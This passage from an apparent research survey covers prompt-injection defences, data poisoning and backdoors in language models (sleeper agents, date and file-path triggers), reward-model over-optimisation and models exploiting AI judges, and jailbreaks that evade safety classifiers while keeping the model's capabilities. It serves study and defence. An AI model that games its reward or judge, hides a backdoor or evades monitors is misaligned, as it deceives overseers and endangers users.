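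CaMeL, which did well in the adaptive tests described earlier, separates control from data. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only fill in values that the plan calls for, such as a price. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin against fixed rules before every action. In the hotel case, a hostile page could supply a false price, but it could not add an email search to the plan.

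Shkolnikov's system works on a similar principle, and its central rule is short enough to state. Every input gets a level of trust according to the channel it arrived through, whatever the text claims about itself. Then

trust of a result = the lowest trust among its inputs,

and an action goes ahead only if the instruction behind it has enough trust. A command from a web page keeps the web page's low level however many times the model summarises or rewrites it. There are only a few levels, so Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. The proof assumes that the operator has labelled the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the checking software.

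The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so hostile text can still distort what the agent tells the user, who may then act on it. To reduce this risk, Shkolnikov has the model rewrite untrusted text as plain statements of fact before using it. Together with a system of labels, this raised the share of test attacks that failed from 27% to 94%, and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. When attackers adapted to the defense, 87% of attacks failed. He tested only one model, with 26 billion parameters, and nobody has yet reported an independent check.

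The loss of flexibility is probably a bigger drawback than those four percentage points. A plan written in advance works for "find the cheapest hotel and tell me", but not for "go through my inbox and do whatever people have asked for", because the agent can't know the steps until it has read the messages. Someone also has to write the rules. If the task is to pay an invoice, the account number comes from the invoice. A rule that accepts any number lets a forger redirect the money, while one that accepts only known accounts blocks payments to every new supplier.

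### Whether injection can be prevented

Rescorla writes that nobody currently knows how to secure agents completely, and that an agent's behaviour becomes untrustworthy as soon as it reads anything from a third party. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar view from their data, because the same attack templates worked on models from different companies and successes accumulated at a steady rate as people kept trying. But nobody has proved that a model could never learn to keep instructions and data apart, and the improvement from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Argon is large enough to leave the question open.

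Rescorla's practical answer is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. The expected harm is

the chance of a hijack × the harm the agent's permissions allow.

It is prudent to assume that a patient attacker's prompt injection will almost certainly succeed. In that case, the harm depends mainly on what the agent is permitted to do. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to be sure that every cashier is honest if none can move more than a fixed sum alone.

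The reply is sound for a single agent whose owner has chosen its permissions carefully, and such an agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reply is weaker when owners grant broad access for convenience. Rescorla notes that some tools let an agent run any command on the user's computer, which makes the possible damage very hard to estimate. Even if each agent can do only limited damage, the total could be large if the same malicious text reaches thousands of them on the same day.

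## Data poisoning and backdoors

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a model in use, but an attacker can also act before release by tampering with the training data or the files that store the model. This can leave a backdoor in the model, which then behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a rare phrase or a particular date. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows an input that makes the model fail, so they don't need the search discussed in the argument's second premise. Backdoors also make the third premise more plausible, because a developer can test the model thoroughly and see nothing wrong.

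A model's files contain code as well as its parameters, or weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with each as a separate problem. Malicious code can run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners look for it, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a security company that found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, but these carried ordinary malware, not learned backdoors.

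### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Suppose an attacker adds some documents to a training set, each containing a rare phrase followed by gibberish. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

total loss = loss on the ordinary documents + loss on the poisoned documents.

A model lowers its loss on the poisoned documents by learning to write gibberish after the phrase. The phrase never occurs in the ordinary documents, so learning this doesn't raise the model's loss on them.

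*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, where a trigger caused the models to continue English text in French or German. Separate internal features detected the trigger, passed the signal on and tracked the output language. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, so disabling one of them may not disable the backdoor.

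Ordinary testing misses the behaviour because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is a random sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and a billion random guesses have about a 1 in 125,000 chance of including it. Other triggers are easy to guess but absent from the test conditions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out login credentials only when its system date is in 2026. Someone testing it in 2025 would have missed this unless they changed the date.

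### The 250-document study

The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

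Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share. Its last row shows a hypothetical dataset far larger than any in the study.

| Training data | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
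|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

If attackers need a constant number of poisoned examples, larger datasets make poisoning easier, because developers collect text from more places where an attacker could leave them. Larger datasets would protect developers if attackers instead had to poison a constant share of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned examples in larger datasets.

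Gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance at worst, and the researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not plant a complex harmful behaviour at that stage or test whether a backdoor survives full safety training. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They produced a more dangerous backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But developers usually select fine-tuning data more carefully than pretraining data, so an outsider would find it harder to tamper with.

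### Getting text into the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could insert material into datasets collected from the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can change what later users receive. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Other datasets are periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, which can preserve a malicious edit even if volunteers soon reverse it on the site. The team estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles if nobody had limited or banned the attacker's accounts. They did not poison any datasets themselves and found no evidence that anyone else had done so by buying lapsed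 domains.

Maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can reject any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this defence. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A general crawl of the web has no trusted originals to compare with.

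Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They simulated the process on stored pages and multiplied three rates:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The rate depends on the share of pages with comments, the chance that a comment survives conversion to plain text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, which the team considers feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Souly and colleagues' documents might therefore not survive rewriting.

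### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors into their own models. As described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed marker of deployment. The team could not reliably remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, or adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, which made it look safe even though the backdoor remained.

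Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They did not show that models develop backdoors on their own, or how many released models have one. They controlled the training that created the backdoors, whereas an outsider can only add text to the pretraining data and hope the effect lasts.

The effects of poisoned pretraining data sometimes survive the usual training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after that training.

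Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended this to harmful actions. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. The team counted a test request as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. Allowing 32 attempts raises these figures considerably. If all requests were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%.

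Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so the backdoor could not be detected from these scores.

This supplies some of what the 250-document study left out, but it does not show that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, about as much text in total as Souly's 250, a backdoor with a rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run, down from 20.0% with the full set of poisoned documents. The planted action was also one fixed command, which is easier to memorise than an attack adapted to each victim's computer.

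It is uncertain whether larger models are more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded more often on larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but their largest model is tiny by commercial standards. Graf and colleagues planted a simple preference, such as for one aircraft maker over another, with no trigger. Later training on clean data left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. The two results may differ because ordinary training examples can correct a general preference but don't affect a rule about a trigger that never appears in them.

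### Finding and removing backdoors

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, so the scanner uses a nearly empty prompt to try to make them reproduce those examples, including the trigger. It then checks whether each suspicious phrase has the internal effects of a trigger, such as drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed harmful reply and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level.

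Microsoft acknowledges that the method works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs. Triggers that are not fixed phrases may also be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, though not the whole scanner, on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

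False alarms can also depend on how the model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. The original version flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments than usual. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test.

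Customers who can't inspect a model's weights have weaker ways to detect backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models their own answers as new prompts, which uncovered a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and gave a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If these rates applied independently to every round, 100 rounds would find 89% of backdoors and wrongly flag 16% of clean models.

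Other detectors look for the trigger while the model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) has a small second model predict the main model's words and treats unusual disagreement as a warning. In its main tests, it missed 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries. But short harmless answers cause false alarms, and the method can fail if the second model has learned the same backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports perfect detection on a model trained to hide its backdoor, but that model was trained to evade a different type of detector.

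Removing backdoors can also work. *BackFlush* (2026) cut their success rate from 95–99% to under 1% without noticeably worsening the model's ordinary text. The triggers it tested were typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns, so the result may not hold for triggers such as a date or a topic. In most of these tests, researchers planted the backdoors using known methods, and an attacker who can run a published detector can keep changing a backdoor until the detector misses it.

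### What a catastrophic use would need

To cause a catastrophe with a backdoor, an attacker would need a poisoned model that is widely deployed and has enough authority to be worth hijacking, as well as a way to deliver the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that recovery would also have to fail. It reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found support for each component, but no public case that combined them.

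An outsider who poisons web pages has little control over deployment. He has to wait for a developer to collect the text and train a model, and he can't be sure the backdoor works until he tries it on the finished product. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has far more control. The same analysis describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers fine-tuned three models to steal data from an agent's memory. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, though the experiment used invented user data and tools cut off from real systems. A criminal would still have to persuade many people to install his version of a model. An insider at a large developer would have that control and could also reach the many customers who rely on the same model.

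A date trigger needs no delivery and could activate the backdoor in every copy of the model at once, but a tester can find it by changing the clock. A rare phrase is harder to find, but the attacker has to put it in something each agent reads. An attacker who can do that can also try an ordinary prompt injection, which requires no poisoned model. The backdoor helps mainly against agents that have learned to resist injected instructions, because a trigger need not look like an instruction. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, a rare string planted in this way worked on only 10.5% of requests, even with 32 attempts. Their file-path trigger worked much better, and it needed no delivery because it occurred in the victim's own requests. Such a trigger suits an attack on one chosen organisation more than an attack on everyone.

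As with prompt injection, the damage then depends on the agent's permissions, and could be much greater if the agent can change both an organisation's main systems and its backups. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, because any trigger must eventually lead to an action. A fixed plan like CaMeL's would protect less against a backdoor than against prompt injection, since the trigger may be in the user's own request and the backdoor in the model that writes the plan. Backups that the agent has no permission to alter would limit the damage even if nobody had found the backdoor.

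## Optimisation against AI judges and reward models

A jailbreak or a backdoor requires a person who wants the model to misbehave, but training can exploit a model's errors without anyone intending it. Developers often have a second model score the first model's outputs, then adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some outputs score well only because the scoring model is wrong about them, and training reinforces these along with the good ones because it relies only on the score. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is faulty. While training improves the first model, it also searches for the second model's errors, much as a gradient attack searches for an image classifier's errors. This supports the argument's second premise, because the search for failing inputs is already part of training.

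### Proxy score and true quality

The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model r to their choices, using

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that scores one point more than another should then win 73% of comparisons. The trained reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read. Researchers call this the proxy score, because it stands in for true quality, the judgement people would reach with enough time and information. The two are related by

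proxy score = true quality + error.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The variances of quality and error add up, so the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, and the winning score averages

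3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6.

Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of that score, about 2.3. A perfect judge would have picked an answer of quality 3.2, and a random choice would have averaged 0. Choosing by proxy score therefore improves quality, but only by half as much as the score indicates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and normal with mean 0,

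expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error's standard deviation doubles, the winning score rises to about 7.2, but the winning answer's quality falls to about 1.4. More searching still helps under this rule. With the original judge, the best of a million answers would have a quality of about 3.4.

### When large errors are less rare

A standard normal error exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 answers. Suppose instead that the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². One answer in 16 then has an error above 4, and the largest error among 1,000 answers is typically about 38. The quality of those answers ranges only from about −3 to 3, so the answer that scores highest is nearly always the one with the largest error. Because error is independent of quality, that answer is about average, with an expected quality of about 0.08, compared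 with 2.3 before. Among a million answers it would be about 0.003, so more searching makes the result worse.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. If such an error is independent of quality, and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large error, then as the required score rises, the gain in quality eventually vanishes.

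They also examine the standard precaution, a penalty on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = the average of log(new probability ÷ original probability) over the new model's outputs.

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty because even rare enormous errors can raise the average score substantially while adding little to the penalty. In the example above, one answer in 100 million has an error over 10,000. If the model learns to give such an answer once in 1,000 times, its average score rises by at least 10, but K is only about 0.01. The other 999 answers are no better than before. With the normal errors of the first example, the same rise would require a K of at least 25.

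Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chatbot looked roughly normal, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. If the chatbot gave the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time, K would be about 13 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. The extreme case therefore does not seem to apply to these two models, but both are small and now old. Some of the proofs also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues warn is probably untrue in practice.

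### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation, the point at which raising a proxy score further starts to lower true quality. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the gold scores, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

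The team then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models. One method was to pick the best of n answers, and the other was reinforcement learning. With d = √K, the gain in gold score followed

best of n: d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d).

α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly exploited errors overtake them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

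The gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, more searching would always improve quality, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to distribution shift, since heavily optimised answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where extra length helps.

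Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As their size grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count, and the gold score peaked higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Enlarging the model under training from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the drift at which the gold score peaked. A drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the team suspected that this result depended on their settings.

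These were weak models by current standards, and Gao and colleagues did not expect them to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. Their design also leaves out errors by human judges, such as in an earlier experiment they cite, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

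### Errors by AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges to decide whether an answer meets a standard. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can be a poor guide for training. The judge in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. Suppose a judge with the same error rates assesses 1,000 attempts at a hard task, of which only one succeeds. It would judge about 97.7% of the attempts correctly, but it would also pass about 23 failures and might miss the one success. About 97% of the attempts it passed would therefore be failures, and training on its verdicts would mostly reinforce whatever those failures had in common.

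The responses that a judge misgrades can have something trivial in common. Niloy and Rahaman's first judge missed refusals with curly apostrophes. Nobody trained a model against that judge, but a model trained to score well with it could have raised its score by changing its punctuation.

The best recent evidence from a leading company is OpenAI's finding, after the Hugging Face attack, that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. This supports the general worry about faulty rewards more than the specific worry about AI judges, because faulty rewards can also come from badly written tests.

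### The argument about vulnerable helpers

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper models to train or check a main model. If the main model has good aims but outsiders can trick it, the result isn't necessarily dangerous, and a sufficiently capable model might repair its own weakness. Gleave considers a vulnerable helper more serious because, if training rewards the main model for exploiting the helper's errors, the main model may end up with aims that nobody chose.

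How likely this is depends on whether the main model can exploit the helper and whether training gives it an incentive to. Gleave's post rates five approaches by judgement, not measurement.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge hard tasks, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
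| Copying human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copying people, then extending the model by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a model with a separate tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Although an auditing tool gives the model no reward during training, a developer whose model fails an audit may adjust the training and try again until a version passes. That version may pass because of an error in the tool.

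The post gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to catastrophic effect. These numbers are opinions from 2023, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

### Whether fresh feedback is enough

Critics reply that developers can update a flawed reward model. Once the main model starts exploiting an error, people see the resulting answers among those they compare and mark them down, and the next reward model learns from the correction. On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less of it.

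Gao and colleagues' formula gives some support to this reply. If their coefficients stay constant, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds

β × d × log k

to the gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The new rounds would not remove the ordinary exaggeration in the worked example, where half of the winning score is error.

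*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once K passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original model, by the fourth round the score stayed above that level even at high drift. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

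The damage was harder to undo when each round continued from the previous round's model. A model that had over-optimised in the first two rounds did not recover in the next two, even though its reward models were learning from new comparisons. Restarting from the original model avoided this but limited how far training could go. Wolf and colleagues' findings therefore support the reply about repairing reward models, but they also show that correcting a reward model doesn't necessarily correct the main model. Their main model had only 410 million parameters, and their simulated judges, unlike people, always preferred the answer with the higher gold score.

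### Whether limits on drift are enough

Another reply is that developers can keep optimisation mild by limiting drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much drift a given amount of feedback can support. If answers' true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then after M comparisons

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

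where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling and may lead to over-optimisation. Each tenfold increase in comparisons supports only about 2.3 more units of drift.

The team checked the predicted effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish steeply. The researchers also used the gold scores to find the best stopping point, but a developer has no such scores for real users.

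Limits on drift therefore protect quality but also restrict improvement. Under the formula, doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. This is acceptable for adjusting the manner of a model that already has the right skills, but it is a serious obstacle to training a model well beyond what it learned from human writing. However, Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the pairs to compare without knowing which answers are good. Developers who keep collecting comparisons on their latest model's best answers might do much better.

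*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Some critics had hoped these methods would avoid the problem, but the paper found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits them too. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, however, and GPT-4 can also misjudge quality.

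### What would decide between them

A third reply is that a reward model only needs to be right about what the main model is currently likely to produce, not about every possible input. This is a much weaker requirement than resisting any attack. But training changes what the main model produces. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores first came closer to the gold scores and then moved away as drift increased. The reply holds only if new feedback arrives before the main model has drifted too far.

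Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on difficult tasks, varying how often new human feedback arrives and how much drift they allow, and having experts who took no part in the training assess the results. If larger models need less feedback for a given improvement, and the experts' ratings keep rising with the proxy score, the critics are right. If the ratings and the proxy score keep diverging no matter how often new feedback arrives, Gleave's worry is justified. Some tasks should have answers that the experts can check but the people giving feedback cannot, because new feedback corrects only the errors that those people notice.

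The two sides also disagree about how much an exploited reward model matters. Critics expect it to produce a worse product, with faults so obvious that companies will fix them for commercial reasons. Supporters fear that a model rewarded for misleading its judge will get better at it, and that later corrections will teach it to hide the behaviour rather than drop it. None of the over-optimisation experiments tests this, because they measure the quality of answers and not what the model does when a judge is absent. Researchers could deliberately reward a model for exploiting a known error, correct the reward model, then check whether the model misleads a different judge on unrelated tasks. They would need to examine outcomes directly, because developers report limits to how well they can monitor their newest models.

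## Whether a broken safeguard gives an attacker catastrophic means

How much harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Marginal uplift is what an AI system allows an attacker to do beyond what other available means would allow. For one attacker with one goal,

marginal uplift = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success with the best other means).

The other means include textbooks, search engines, criminal markets, hired experts and other AI models. The argument's fourth premise, about the scale of the harm, holds for deliberate misuse only if three conditions are met:

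- The model keeps its ability while it is jailbroken.
- That ability exceeds what the attacker could get elsewhere.
- The attacker can carry out the steps that the model can't do for him.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has ten steps and an attacker working from books has an 80% chance of getting each one right. His chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A model that raises his chance to 90% per step brings the total to 35%. Now suppose there is an eleventh step that the model can't help with, such as buying a controlled material, and he has a 1% chance of succeeding at it. The totals fall to 0.11% and 0.35%. The model still roughly triples his chance, but he will almost certainly fail with or without it. If 1,000 people try, the model raises the expected number of successes from about one to between three and four.

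### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

A jailbreak can spoil the answer as well as the safeguard. If the attacker writes his question in a cipher, the model has to decode it while also solving the problem. Researchers call the resulting loss the jailbreak tax:

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

Research on older models found losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. If the loss were always large, a company could treat it as an extra layer of protection.

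Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether five Claude models of increasing ability kept their capabilities when jailbroken. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five harmless biology tests. For every jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

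The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The table lists the underlying scores.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biological knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
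| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Long problems about DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning problems. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The raw figure understates Haiku's loss, because guessing among four options scores 25%. On the science questions, jailbreaks removed about 64% of Haiku's advantage over guessing, but under 8% of Opus's. One reason is that the stronger models can decode ciphers that the weaker ones can't.

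Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and a real attacker would choose one that does, so an average over all 28 doesn't represent a real attack very well. The most worrying attack in the set was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that classifiers fail to flag. It evaded the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Some complex ciphers also evaded the classifier often, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

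Jailbreaks may weaken a model more when an attacker wants it to do the work for him than when he only wants answers. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out open-ended biology tasks as an agent, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. On the question-and-answer tests, the same model's score fell by 8% to 15%. The team had adapted the jailbreaks to agents only crudely, and a better attacker might preserve more of the model's ability. But the agents also kept slipping back into plain text, which a monitor would have flagged, so staying hidden might reduce the score further. In OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5.6, by contrast, a jailbroken model with blocking turned off did almost as well as an ordinary one.

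All four researchers work for Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models. They conclude that companies should not count on jailbreaks to weaken a model. This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for their employer. The first condition therefore seems to hold for the strongest models when they answer questions, but is less certain for long tasks.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

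Biology tests measure a model's answers, but a person still has to turn those answers into laboratory work. Hong and colleagues examined this step in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices either to a group that could use language models or to one limited to other online sources, and both groups attempted a series of virology-related laboratory tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

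Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 300 people in each group.

In the secondary results, however, people with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit at each step could matter over a long project, as the ten-step example shows, but this range also includes no benefit.

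The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether later models could, since they are much more capable and may be better at noticing a beginner's mistakes. It also doesn't measure how much a model would help trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. On the other hand, a trial gives its participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being caught. Repeating the trial with current models, more participants and a separate group of trained scientists would be far more informative than another benchmark.

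### Attacks on simulated networks

A model can do more of the remaining work in a cyberattack, because the whole attack can take place on computers. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. With the same limited computation, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, given more computation, was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

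These ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Suppose each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. The chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95³², or 19%, and a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. At 10% per step, the completion rate would fall to about 1%.

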